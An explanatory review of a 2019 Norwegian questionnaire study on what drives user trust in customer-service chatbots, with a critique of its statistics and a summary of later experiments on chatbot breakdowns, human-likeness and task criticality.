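# The Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli model of trust in customer-service chatbots

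## What did the study ask, and how did it try to find out?

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions in ordinary written language, usually in a chat window on a company's website. Følstad and Skjuve (2019), in *Chatbots for Customer Service*, distinguish two waves. The "virtual agents" of the early 2000s answered frequently asked questions. The second wave began around 2016, when large technology companies promoted conversational software and language processing improved. Companies hoped for cheaper and more efficient service, but customers took up the new chatbots more slowly than the industry had expected. Researchers began to ask what would make people trust them.

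In *An Initial Model of Trust in Chatbots for Customer Service* (2019), Cecilie Bertinussen Nordheim, Asbjørn Følstad and Cato Alexander Bjørkli asked 154 people who had just used a chatbot what affected their trust in it. The three worked at the University of Oslo and at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. They used the answers to build an "initial model" in which a user's trust depends on the chatbot's perceived expertise and responsiveness, perceived risk, the user's view of the company, and the user's general readiness to trust new technology. They did not test the model on new answers, and they had no scale for responsiveness or for the company's brand.

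### How the chatbots worked

Most customer-service chatbots of that period were intent-based. The user typed a request in free text, and a machine-learning classifier matched it to one entry in a fixed list of known requests, or intents. The chatbot then returned the answer the company had prepared for that intent. The two Norwegian chatbots that Følstad and Skjuve describe had several thousand intents each. The chatbot often asked follow-up questions, with a choice of replies, before it gave an answer with links to the company's website. When it had no answer, or the user did not like the one it gave, it could hand the conversation to a human employee.

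Designers usually arrange the intents in a hierarchy. *Understanding the User Experience of Customer Service Chatbots* (Kvale, Freddi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message about invoices, after which the chatbot may ask whether the user wants to see an invoice, pay one or ask about a particular one. The chatbot in that study, Telmi, belonged to the telecom company Telenor and could recognise more than 2,700 intents. A longer list covers more requests but gives the classifier more chances to choose wrongly, and the user may then get a correct answer to a different question. A chatbot can also miss a request that is on its list. *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) classes both errors as conversational breakdown.

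Of the 24 users Følstad and Skjuve interviewed, 16 had wanted simple help, for instance with logging in or finding something on the company's website. Many chatbots of the time did little more than answer common questions, as Nordheim and colleagues observe, and did not always require the user to log in.

A chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, writes a new reply each time. Developers steer it with written instructions and often add retrieval-augmented generation, a search step that fetches relevant passages from the company's documents before the model replies. In *Conversational Assistants in Knowledge-Intensive Contexts*, Kernan Freire, Wang and Niforatos (2024) built two assistants for factory workers, one intent-based and one using a language model, and had students attempt eight tasks with one of them. The median student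 completed all the tasks with the language-model assistant and 88% with the intent-based one. Students also rated the language-model assistant more usable. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than the models of 2026, so the gap in flexibility has presumably widened.

Intent-based systems and language models also make different errors. Kernan Freire and colleagues point out that when an intent-based system fails, the user can usually see the misunderstanding. A language model can hallucinate, meaning that it invents a plausible answer. *LLM Hallucinations in Conversational AI for Customer Service* (2025) reports a survey of 274 potential users, in which every type of hallucination had the potential to damage trust. Respondents considered false information especially serious when it could hurt the customer.

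Companies were slow to move away from intent-based chatbots. In 2024, Følstad and colleagues still described customer-service chatbots as overwhelmingly intent-based. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from scripted chatbots to agents that keep track of context, act through other software and resolve complex cases from start to finish. The people who filled in the 2019 questionnaire were almost certainly judging the older kind, which gave answers that someone at the company had approved and made mistakes that users had a fair chance of spotting.

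### What the authors meant by trust

Nordheim and colleagues draw on two definitions of trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. Madsen and Gregor, writing in 2000 about computer systems that advise people, defined it as how confident the user is in what the system recommends, does or decides, and how willing the user is to go along with it.

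Both definitions combine a belief with a willingness to act on it. A customer who trusts a bank's chatbot in this sense believes its answer about a fee and pays the fee without calling the bank to check.

Nordheim and colleagues turned to research on websites for the causes of trust. *On-line trust*, by Corritore, Kracher and Wiedenbeck (2003), proposed a model of trust between people and websites that give information or carry out transactions. In that model, trust depends on how credible, easy to use and risky people perceive a site to be. Credibility consists of honesty, expertise, predictability and reputation. Nordheim and colleagues kept ease of use, risk and every part of credibility except honesty.

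Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli added two factors, human-likeness and the user's propensity to trust technology. They included human-likeness because a chatbot, unlike a web page, converses, and because a 2016 experiment by de Visser and colleagues had found that users' trust in more humanlike agents fell less when the agents failed. They included propensity to trust because some people are more willing than others to trust any new product.

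Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli had also interviewed 13 chatbot users for *What Makes Users Trust a Chatbot for Customer Service?* (Følstad, Nordheim and Bjørkli, 2018), and a year later they still knew of no other study of the subject. The users said their trust depended partly on how well the chatbot interpreted requests and gave advice, how humanlike it was, how it presented itself and whether it looked professional, though their views on human-likeness were mixed. They also mentioned the company behind the chatbot, security and privacy, and the risk that went with the topic of their request. Researchers can use 13 interviews to identify what might matter to users, but can hardly tell from them how much each factor matters.

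### Seven candidate factors and two aims

The questionnaire study began with seven candidate factors in three groups.

| Group | Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Perceived expertise | How knowledgeable, experienced and competent the user judges the chatbot to be |
| Chatbot | Predictability | How consistently the chatbot behaves, in the user's view |
| Chatbot | Human-likeness | How far the chatbot looks or talks like a person |
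| Chatbot | Ease of use | How simple the user finds the interaction |
| Environment | Perceived risk | How likely the user thinks a bad outcome is |
| Environment | Reputation | What the user believes other people think of the chatbot |
| User | Propensity to trust technology | The user's general tendency to trust new technology, whatever the product |

All seven concern perception or temperament. The researchers did not check the chatbots' answers, so a chatbot that gave wrong answers in a confident, professional tone could score well on perceived expertise.

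Reputation, which is easy to confuse with brand perception, here means the reputation of the chatbot itself. Brand perception is the user's existing view of the company that runs it. Although the interviewees in 2018 had talked about the company, the authors wrote a scale for the chatbot's reputation but not for brand perception, so the brand could appear in the results only if participants mentioned it in their own words.

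Nordheim and colleagues largely assumed that all seven factors have some effect on trust. They wanted to rank the factors by how much of the variation in trust between users each one explains. To do this, they entered all seven together into a multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor relates to trust while the others stay fixed.

The researchers also wanted to find out whether trust in chatbots involved something peculiar to them that research on websites and other interactive systems might have missed. They had seen hints of this in the interviews. For this part of the study they made no predictions, but asked an open question and derived their categories from the replies.

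### Recruitment

Users saw the invitation to take part at the end of a real conversation with one of four chatbots, each belonging to a different Norwegian consumer service provider. Anyone who accepted went straight to the questionnaire and could enter a lottery for a tablet computer. The researchers chose Norway partly because its banks, telecom companies and municipalities were early users of chatbots, and 92% of Norwegians aged 16 to 79 had a smartphone. They thought findings there might indicate what would happen later in other markets.

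Participants recruited this way had come with a question of their own and had the conversation fresh in mind, which is an advantage over a laboratory study with invented tasks. But they were also self-selected. A customer who gave up in irritation halfway through probably never saw the invitation, and some who did see it will have ignored it. Nordheim and colleagues give no response rate. When Kvale and colleagues surveyed users of Telmi in 2020, 18% of those invited replied.

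The researchers received 175 responses and excluded 21, leaving 154. Four respondents were under 18, and one gave the same score throughout. Seven completed less than half of the questionnaire, and four answered the open questions with nonsense, a joke or nothing at all. The last five apparently missed that three statements were worded in the opposite direction from the rest, which suggests that they were not reading closely.

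### The questionnaire

No scale for trust in chatbots existed, so Nordheim and colleagues adapted older ones, often by replacing "website" with "chatbot". They measured trust and each of the seven factors with five statements, which participants rated from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely). The trust statements included "I trust this chatbot" and "I'm suspicious of this chatbot", the second of which was scored in reverse. One statement for perceived expertise was "I feel very confident about the chatbot's competence", which they adapted from a statement about a firm's top management.

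The study measures trust as a user's self-reported confidence in the chatbot, averaged over ratings of five statements. Both definitions of trust include a willingness to act, but none of the statements concerns what the participant would do based on the chatbot's answer.

After collecting the answers, Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli checked that the statements in each scale belonged together. They used a principal component analysis, which groups statements according to how participants' ratings of them rise and fall together. They dropped three statements as a result, two on ease of use and one on reputation. All eight scales had adequate internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of it, exceeded 0.70 for each).

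The trust scale was the least clear-cut of the eight. Only the statement that the chatbot "appears deceptive" loaded strongly on a separate trust component (0.70). "I trust this chatbot" loaded at 0.26 on that component and 0.37 on the expertise component, and "I experience this chatbot as trustworthy" loaded at 0.32 and 0.48. Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli did not find this surprising for such a broad concept or consider it a critical problem. Still, participants do not seem to have distinguished sharply between trusting a chatbot and thinking it competent, and this overlap may make the link between the two look stronger than it is.

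The open question, in Nordheim's translation from the Norwegian, was "What makes you experience trust in this chatbot?" This wording presupposes some trust, so it invites reasons for confidence more than reasons for doubt. Of the 154 participants, 146 gave a meaningful reply. Two analysts, one of them Nordheim, independently sorted the replies into categories. A reply could fall into several categories or none. The analysts' agreement was adequate for every category in the final set, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, above 0.70.

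### Who took part

The sample was 48% women and 52% men. Ages ranged from 18 to 83, with a mean of 41, though 20 people did not give theirs. The group was well educated, with 37% having one to three years of higher education and another 42% having four or more.

Most participants were new to chatbots; 57% had used one only one to three times before, and 19% more than ten times. They therefore judged trust largely on first impressions, often on little more than the conversation they had just finished. Nordheim and colleagues suspected that these early users were also more open to new technology, and more willing to take risks with it, than people who would start using chatbots later.

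## Which factors predicted trust, and how well do the data support the model?

### Seven factors in one equation

The study used multiple regression, which fits a single equation to all the users' answers. The equation predicts a user's trust by multiplying the user's score on each factor by a number, called a coefficient, and adding up the results. The software chooses the coefficients that bring the predictions as close as possible to the trust scores users gave. If two users gave the same ratings on six of the scales but different ratings on the seventh, the seventh factor's coefficient indicates how much their predicted trust differs.

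Nordheim and colleagues report standardised coefficients (β). Each β is the predicted change in trust, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay fixed. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 1.72 points for perceived expertise and 1.10 for ease of use.

| Factor | β | Approximate 95% interval | p |
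|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived expertise | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 | < 0.01 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.30 | < 0.01 |
| Perceived risk | −0.17 | −0.30 to −0.04 | < 0.05 |
| Human-likeness | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Ease of use | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Predictability | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Reputation | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.85 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if the factor had no link with trust when the other factors are held fixed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but dividing β by the reported t-value gives the standard error, and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of β. The interval for reputation is especially rough because its β is so close to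 zero that rounding noticeably affects the calculation.

Together the seven factors explained about 60% of the variance in trust (R² = 0.60, adjusted for the number of factors). Perceived expertise, propensity to trust technology and perceived risk were statistically significant predictors, and human-likeness was borderline. Neither gender nor age made a detectable difference to trust, though Nordheim and colleagues thought such differences might appear once chatbots reached a wider public.

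The coefficients are modest when converted to questionnaire points. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived expertise (1.72 points) predicts about 0.37 points more trust (the coefficient, 0.31, times the standard deviation of trust, 1.19). With all other ratings unchanged, a user would have to rate the chatbot's expertise nearly five points higher for the equation to predict one extra point of trust.

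### What users wrote

The 146 meaningful replies to the open question fell into the following categories, some of them into more than one.

| Category | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: correct answers | 41 | 28.1% |
| Responsiveness | 27 | 18.5% |
| Brand | 25 | 17.1% |
| Expertise: concrete answers | 24 | 16.4% |
| Expertise: interpretation of the request | 14 | 9.6% |
| Expertise: eloquent answers | 14 | 9.6% |
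| Trust not relevant, or no trust | 11 | 7.5% |
| Perceived risk | 9 | 6.2% |
| Human-likeness | 9 | 6.2% |
| Chance of transfer to a human | 7 | 4.8% |
| Absence of marketing | 6 | 4.1% |

Another 15 replies fitted none of these. Across the four expertise categories, users described a competent chatbot as one that understood the question and gave a correct, relevant answer that was short, unambiguous and professionally worded. Some valued a chatbot that was open about what it could not do.

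Users who mentioned responsiveness liked getting help at once, and some compared it with waiting for a member of staff. One wrote, "Quick answer. Do not have to wait in queue". A few noticed that an instant reply showed the chatbot was a machine, and suggested a short delay for customers who preferred a more humanlike chatbot. Those who mentioned the brand usually reasoned that a company they already trusted would have set up its chatbot properly. Nordheim and colleagues write that only expertise came up more often than brand, although in their own count responsiveness also came up more often, by two replies.

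### From the results to the five-factor model

Nordheim and colleagues built the model from the factors that explained the most variation in the regression and those that users mentioned most often in their own words.

| Factor in the model | Evidence from the regression | Evidence from the free text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived expertise | β = 0.31 | The most frequent theme, in four categories |
| Responsiveness | None: no scale | 18.5% |
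| Perceived risk | β = −0.17 | 6.2% |
| Brand perception | None: no scale | 17.1% |
| Propensity to trust technology | β = 0.18 | 7.5% doubted that trust applied, or had none |

The 60% figure is for the seven original factors, four of which Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli then dropped. It does not apply to the five-factor model, because responsiveness and brand perception were never part of the equation. The study contains no estimate of how much the five factors explain together. The researchers considered the free-text evidence strong enough to recommend both new factors for future analyses, and noted that someone would first have to develop scales for them.

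A reason people give for trusting a chatbot may explain little of the difference in trust between users. Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli use this reasoning when they leave out ease of use. Its average rating was 6.29 out of 7, and they argue that a quality almost everyone sees in a chatbot cannot do much to distinguish trusting users from doubtful ones. They do not consider whether the same applies to responsiveness. Automated chatbots generally reply to everyone within moments, so speed could be a real reason for trust and still have a coefficient near zero.

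The free-text support for propensity to trust technology is also weaker than it appears. Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli treat the 11 sceptical replies as a sign that people differ in their readiness to trust. One of these users disliked robots and wanted human contact, which fits that interpretation. But another refused to apply the word "trust" to things that are not alive, while still thinking chatbots well suited to easy tasks. The regression is better evidence for this factor than the free-text replies.

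The authors also left out predictability, which they judged redundant because it correlated with perceived expertise at 0.61 and no user described anything like it. They left out reputation, which they thought had no effect because chatbots were so new that few users could have heard about them from others. They left out human-likeness because they considered it a weaker predictor than the three significant factors, and they left out transfer to a human and the absence of marketing because fewer than 5% of replies mentioned either. They called the model "initial" because they expected the selection of factors to change. Reputation and access to human staff might matter more once chatbots were common, and perceived expertise might matter less if most chatbots became reasonably good.

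### Why risk and not human-likeness?

The least convincing choice in the model is to favour perceived risk over human-likeness. Their regression coefficients are the same size (0.17) with opposite signs, and nine people mentioned each factor. Yet Nordheim and colleagues treat the nine replies about risk as support for the regression result, and the nine about human-likeness as a sign that it matters little.

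Only the p-values distinguish risk from human-likeness, and they differ because the estimate for risk is more precise. Its standard error is about 0.065, compared with 0.087 for human-likeness. In a regression like this one, a larger standard error means that a factor overlaps more with the others and is harder to isolate, not that its link with trust is weaker.

The blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* explains the general mistake with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the estimate of 25 is statistically significant, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of about 14 and could easily be due to chance. The estimates for risk and human-likeness do not differ.

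There are better grounds than the p-values for including risk in the model. Much of the earlier literature treats risk as essential to trust, and some theorists hold that trust has no meaning without it. The open question also did little to prompt people to mention dangers, so nine replies may understate how much risk matters.

A later survey had similar results. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) used regression to test seven factors with answers from 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. The factors were those of the 2019 study, except that transparency replaced propensity to trust technology. Perceived expertise (0.34) and risk (0.19) were the only significant predictors, while human-likeness had a coefficient of −0.01. The coefficient for risk is positive because the students rated how well ChatGPT dealt with ethical risks, which is different from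 a bank customer's worry that something will go wrong. The result makes the 2019 selection of factors more plausible, but it comes from a different product and a different kind of user.

### How firm is the ranking?

Nordheim and colleagues report that perceived expertise explained "by far" the most variation in trust, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The β for perceived expertise is 0.13 higher than the β for propensity to trust technology, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.11 if the two estimates are independent. The data are therefore compatible with both a large lead and no lead.

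Expertise's lead also depends partly on the unit of comparison. Users disagreed more about the chatbots' expertise than about anything else in the questionnaire, so one standard deviation, the unit β uses, is a large step for expertise. The published figures imply that a one-point rise in perceived expertise on the questionnaire goes with about 0.21 points more trust, compared with 0.17 for propensity to trust technology and 0.14 for ease of use. A one-point rise in perceived risk goes with about 0.15 points less trust. On this measure ease of use, which the model omits, comes close to risk, which it includes. Neither unit is the correct one, and *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* cites critics who call ranking factors by β "dubious" and "misleading".

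Another difficulty is that perceived expertise and predictability are correlated. A regression coefficient reflects only what a factor adds to the others, so neither coefficient fully captures the variation in trust that both factors explain. *The relevance of basic numerical skills for fraction processing*, a study of arithmetic, uses relative weight analysis to deal with this problem, dividing the explained variance among correlated factors. Such an analysis of the 2019 answers might well have given predictability a larger share.

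Perceived expertise is still probably the strongest predictor of trust, since it was also the main theme in the free-text replies. The order of the other factors is much less certain.

### Does the trust scale measure trust?

A regression of trust on expertise is informative only if the two scales measure different things. *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales* (Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters) describes discriminant validation as a check on how far concepts that are distinct in theory are also distinct in the data. The principal component analysis in the 2019 study gives some reason to doubt that trust and expertise are distinct in its data. The two most direct trust statements, "I trust this chatbot" and "I experience this chatbot as trustworthy", grouped more closely with the expertise statements than with the rest of the trust scale.

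The trust scale also overlaps with the other two significant factors. The statement that the chatbot would not act to the user's disadvantage loaded almost as strongly on the component for propensity to trust technology (0.30, ignoring the sign) as on the trust component (0.34). The statement about suspicion loaded partly on the risk component. The coefficients of all three significant factors may therefore partly reflect their overlap with the trust scale. Nordheim and colleagues did not consider the overlap critical and do not connect it to the coefficients.

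Part of the trouble may be that researchers disagree about what is part of trust and what is a cause of it. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a newer questionnaire that treats competence and perceived risk as two of the four dimensions of trust, alongside an emotional dimension and one for benevolence and integrity. The four were statistically distinguishable, so researchers can measure competence separately from the rest. But if competence is part of trust, a regression that predicts trust from perceived expertise is partly predicting trust from one of its own components.

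Another problem is that the trust score treats an absence of suspicion as the same thing as trust. Two of the five trust statements were negatively worded, about suspicion and deception, and came from a scale for trust in automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Nordheim and colleagues reversed the scores on both and averaged them with the other three.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale by Jian and colleagues on 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle, one performing well and the other badly, and rated both. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the ratings better than a single-factor model. The two scores correlated at −0.70, whereas the scale's designers had found trust and distrust to be almost exact opposites. Scharowski and colleagues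 advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately, and not to reverse the scores on the negative statements and average them with the rest. They acknowledge that people sometimes misread negative wording, which can produce two factors even when a scale measures only one thing.

In the 2019 data, the statements about deception and suspicion had the highest loadings on the trust component. That component may have measured something closer to an absence of distrust, while much of the users' positive trust correlated with their opinion of the chatbot's competence.

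Another risk is that customers who were pleased with the conversation gave high ratings on every question, since each user rated the chatbot's expertise and their own trust in one sitting, on the same seven-point scale. The resulting distortion, called common method variance, can affect any questionnaire of this type, though researchers have long debated how serious it is (one review is titled *Methodological Threat or Myth?*). If the distortion was present here, it probably made the 60% figure too high.

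### Satisfied customers with little at stake

Average trust was 5.57 out of 7 and average perceived risk 2.12. Most users were content with the chatbot and saw little danger in using it. Because the data contain few cases of real distrust, the regression mainly describes what separates fairly trusting users from very trusting ones. The risk coefficient also comes mostly from people who saw little risk, and could be quite different among customers disputing a charge or applying for a loan. Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli see the high ratings as an advantage, arguing that the findings may hold for chatbots that give the adequate service companies want.

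The open question took trust for granted, which strengthened this tilt. *From Opinions to Outcomes*, a guide to survey methods for medical researchers, warns against such leading questions. The questionnaire ended with a second open question, about what users would change in the chatbot. It probably attracted more complaints, but Nordheim and colleagues left the answers out of the paper for lack of space.

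Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli list four limitations. They acknowledge that their scales were imperfect and need further validation. They studied only four chatbots, all in Norway, and trust may work differently in other cultures. Because most participants were new to chatbots, the researchers wanted the study repeated once the technology was familiar. Their list omits the wording of the question, the uncertainty of the ranking and the choice between risk and human-likeness.

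The remaining limitation is the most serious for a model of what affects trust. Questionnaire answers may differ from what people do, and correlations cannot establish causes. Perceived expertise may well produce trust, and Nordheim and colleagues suggest that it does, because users named it as their reason. But people are not always right about why they trust something, and a customer who already trusts the bank may overestimate what its chatbot knows. Propensity to trust technology seems less likely to be a result of trusting the chatbot, since it should exist before the conversation starts, but users rated it afterwards and a good experience could have raised their ratings. Nordheim and colleagues recommended experiments, or studies that follow users over time, to settle such questions.

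## Did later experiments bear the model out?

Nordheim and colleagues recommended experiments because their questionnaire could not show what causes trust. An experimenter randomly assigns people to different versions of a chatbot, so any difference in trust between the groups must come from the version or from chance.

Følstad later ran two such experiments with Effie Lai-Chong Law of Durham University and Nena van As of boost.ai, the company whose software ran the test chatbots. They varied how well the chatbot performed, how humanlike it was and how critical the user's task was. Performance relates to perceived expertise, and criticality relates less directly to perceived risk. The researchers did not try to test the five-factor model as a whole. They did not vary responsiveness or brand, and they could not have assigned participants a propensity to trust technology.

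### Expertise: what a failure does to trust

Law, Følstad and van As (2022), in *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, asked 251 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, to use a chatbot for a fictitious bank. Everyone had the same three tasks in the same order: look up loan interest rates, find out how to apply for a loan, and book an appointment with an adviser. The tasks took about six minutes on average. The experiment used six versions of the chatbot, combining two levels of human-likeness with three levels of performance.

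The chatbot's performance differed only on the second task. In the version without a breakdown, it answered the question about loan applications at once. In the version with breakdown and repair, it replied that it had not understood and asked the user to rephrase, then answered properly. In the version without repair, it failed again, either apologising or reporting that it could not respond, and left the task unfinished.

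Participants then rated their overall trust on a seven-point scale, using three statements about whether they could depend on, rely on and count on the chatbot for customer service. They rated their trust for each task using three similar statements. Unlike the 2019 trust scale, this one had no statements about suspicion or deception.

| Version | Overall trust | Trust on second task | Trust on third task |
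|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike, no breakdown | 5.32 | 5.64 | 5.61 |
| Humanlike, breakdown with repair | 4.84 | 4.88 | 5.38 |
| Humanlike, breakdown without repair | 3.46 | 1.40 | 5.21 |
| Plain, no breakdown | 4.72 | 4.77 | 5.23 |
| Plain, breakdown with repair | 4.59 | 4.55 | 5.32 |
| Plain, breakdown without repair | 3.29 | 1.33 | 5.06 |

Performance affected trust far more than human-likeness did. The effect size η for overall trust was 0.23 for performance and 0.018 for human-likeness, where η is the share of the variation in trust that a factor explains once the other factor's contribution is set aside. Averaged over the humanlike and plain versions, overall trust was about 5.0 without a breakdown, 4.7 after a repaired one and 3.4 after an unrepaired one. The gap between 5.0 and 4.7 was not statistically significant, so asking a customer to rephrase once appears to reduce trust little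 if the second answer is right. The repair always worked in this experiment, but Law and colleagues point out that it sometimes will not in real use.

The drop to about 1.4 on the failed task is partly to be expected, because participants were rating whether they could rely on help that the chatbot had just failed to give. The fall of 1.6 points in overall trust is better evidence, because it concerns the chatbot's usefulness for customer service in general.

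This is good support for the model's main factor, but Law and colleagues varied what the chatbot did without measuring perceived expertise. A chatbot that breaks down is also slower to help, less predictable and harder to use, and any of these could have lowered trust.

In an independent experiment for a master's thesis at Tilburg University, *The Impact of GenAI-Disclosure on the Evaluation of Chatbot Conversations*, de Kock (2025) asked 203 people to find the price of a flight and of extra luggage from a fictitious airline's chatbot. For about half of them, the chatbot answered the luggage question with the price of extra legroom. Their trust afterwards averaged 3.59 out of 7, compared with 4.72 among those who got the right answer. De Kock recruited largely through personal and professional contacts, so the sample is not representative. The result is still in the same direction as that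 of the 2022 experiment, which used a different kind of breakdown and a different trust scale. De Kock measured perceived expertise only before the conversation, so this experiment also cannot show whether the wrong answer reduced trust by making the chatbot seem less competent.

De Kock also tried to raise perceived expertise with a label. The chatbot introduced itself to about half the participants as "powered by ChatGPT" and to the rest simply as a chatbot. The label made no significant difference to perceived expertise (4.24 with it, 4.05 without) or to trust. Both versions returned pre-written answers, so the experiment tested the effect of a well-known name, not how people react to a language model. Both introductions also called the chatbot an expert, and trust rose from 3.96 to 4.45 after participants read them. It is impossible to tell whether the claim of expertise caused the rise,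 because no group read a more modest introduction.

Perceived competence seems to matter in public services too. In another master's thesis, Rønning interviewed staff at NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, about its chatbot Frida, and surveyed citizens who had used public-sector chatbots. Trust depended largely on how competent people thought the chatbot was, and it weakened quickly when the chatbot fell short of high expectations. Rønning did not run an experiment, so these findings, like those of the 2019 study, are weak evidence about what causes trust.

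### Human-likeness: a small effect and no cushion

The humanlike chatbot in the 2022 experiment was called Robin, had a picture of a person and used greetings and pleasantries. The plain one had an abstract icon, called itself an automated agent and kept to the point. Averaged over the three levels of performance, overall trust was about 0.4 points higher for the humanlike version, which was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Law and colleagues overlook this result when they write in their discussion that human-likeness raised trust only on the first task.

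The experiment supports Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli's 2019 view that human-likeness is a weaker predictor of trust, but it gives no reason to think the effect is zero.

It also helps explain why the 2019 regression could not easily separate human-likeness from the other factors. The chatbot's performance affected how humanlike participants rated it (η = 0.09) more than its name, picture and manner did (η = 0.057). People evidently find a chatbot more humanlike when it understands them.

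Law and colleagues also did not find the effect that de Visser's team had reported, in which people lose less trust in humanlike agents when they fail. An unrepaired breakdown lowered overall trust by 1.9 points for the humanlike chatbot and 1.4 points for the plain one, but the difference was well within chance. Ratings of the failed task itself can't be used to test for the effect, because they were close to the bottom of the scale for both chatbots.

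Law and colleagues cite two more studies that, like De Visser's experiments, point the other way. In a 2016 study by Hamacher and others, a robot with humanlike expressions kept people's favour despite its mistakes. In a 2017 study by Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, humanlike features mattered as much to trust as performance did. Law and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Their own chatbot had no body and the conversations were short, which may have weakened any effect of human-likeness. The bank was also invented, so participants had no relationship with it and probably cared only about whether the chatbot could do the job.

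Most conversations with customer-service chatbots are short and practical too, so the 2022 result may apply to them better than studies of robots do. The second reason is more worrying because a bank's customer of twenty years may care how its chatbot speaks to them.

### How far trust recovers

Even participants who had experienced an unrepaired breakdown earlier rated their trust on the third task above 5. Law and colleagues concluded that users can trust a chatbot again after it fails. But participants gave all their ratings in one questionnaire at the end, so the scores mainly show that people judge a chatbot's help task by task. Researchers have to ask about trust during the conversation to track how it changes.

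In 2024, Følstad and colleagues gave 257 people in Britain three banking tasks each and asked after each one how much they trusted the chatbot. In a 2×4 design, the tasks were of high or low criticality, and the chatbot broke down on the first, second or third task, or not at all. It never repaired a breakdown. Trust was always between 1.0 and 1.2 on the failed task, and between 5.0 and 6.1 on the next task when the chatbot handled it properly.

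Overall trust, which participants rated at the very end, recovered less completely.

| Tasks | No breakdown | Breakdown on first task | Breakdown on second task | Breakdown on third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Low criticality | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The later the breakdown came, the lower overall trust was. Følstad and colleagues offer two explanations. People may remember a recent failure more vividly, or successes after an early failure may restore trust. Their design cannot separate the two, because a participant whose breakdown came early always had more successes afterwards. Even when two successes in a row followed the breakdown, overall trust was still 0.8 or 0.9 points below that of people who had seen no breakdown.

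Følstad and colleagues also suggest that participants judged a late failure less harshly on the task itself. That suggestion is based on a table that repeats the overall scores where the third-task scores should be. The correct scores, which appear elsewhere in the paper, are 1.18 and 1.19, about as low as those for the earlier failures.

Recovery also requires the customer to stay. Participants had to finish all three tasks, whereas a real customer can close the window after the first bad answer. The breakdown is then the last thing they experience, as in the condition that produced the lowest overall trust.

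### Risk: do critical tasks lower trust?

To choose the tasks, Følstad and colleagues had 63 people rate 60 banking tasks for complexity, risk and the need for personal treatment. The researchers used the ratings to group the tasks statistically into a high-criticality and a low-criticality cluster, then took three typical tasks from each. The high-criticality tasks concerned a bank card that a cash machine had swallowed, an unknown transaction, and insurance for driving abroad. The others were about loan interest rates, automatic payments and the cost of changing bank.

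Before the conversation, participants with critical tasks reported that they would need to trust the chatbot more and that they were less likely to use one for such tasks. After the conversation, criticality had no significant effect on overall trust (p = 0.21), and a breakdown did not reduce trust significantly more when the task was critical.

Task criticality differs from perceived risk, so this result is not necessarily evidence against perceived risk as a factor in the model. Perceived risk concerns the use of the chatbot, whereas criticality concerns the task and also includes its complexity and the need for personal treatment. A customer may be alarmed by an unknown transaction and still see no danger in reporting it to a chatbot.

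The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of the expected size. Overall trust was lower for critical tasks in all four breakdown conditions, by about 0.2 points on average. The 2019 coefficient for risk implies a difference of about 0.2 points for each standard deviation of perceived risk. If the true difference were that small, an experiment with 257 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

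One of the critical tasks, the unknown transaction, did draw lower ratings. In the group with no breakdowns, trust was 4.46 for that task, compared with 5.90 for the swallowed card and 5.58 for the car insurance. Participants considered the transaction task riskier, more complex and more personal than the other two, which Følstad and colleagues think may explain the lower trust. But the chatbot usually ended that conversation by promising that a member of staff would be in touch, so participants may have trusted it less because it hadn't solved their problem.

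Følstad and colleagues also warn that the tasks were artificial, since nobody had really lost a card or any money. After a breakdown on a critical task, one participant felt "slightly frustrated but relieved it's only an experiment". The researchers suspect that people could relate a one-line task description to their own lives more easily than a detailed conversation about someone else's bank account. That would explain why criticality mattered before the conversation but not after it. The swallowed-card task may have weakened the comparison further, since participants rated it as less complex and less personal than the other critical tasks.

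An earlier experiment by Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021) did find an effect of criticality. As Følstad and colleagues describe it, telling people they were dealing with a chatbot reduced trust more when the service was critical. The 2024 experiment could not test this, since everyone in it knew they were using a chatbot. The two studies disagree more directly about breakdowns, because Mozafari's team found that the effect of a breakdown on trust did depend on criticality. Følstad and colleagues suggest that what happens in a conversation may outweigh the worries people bring to it, and they call for more research.

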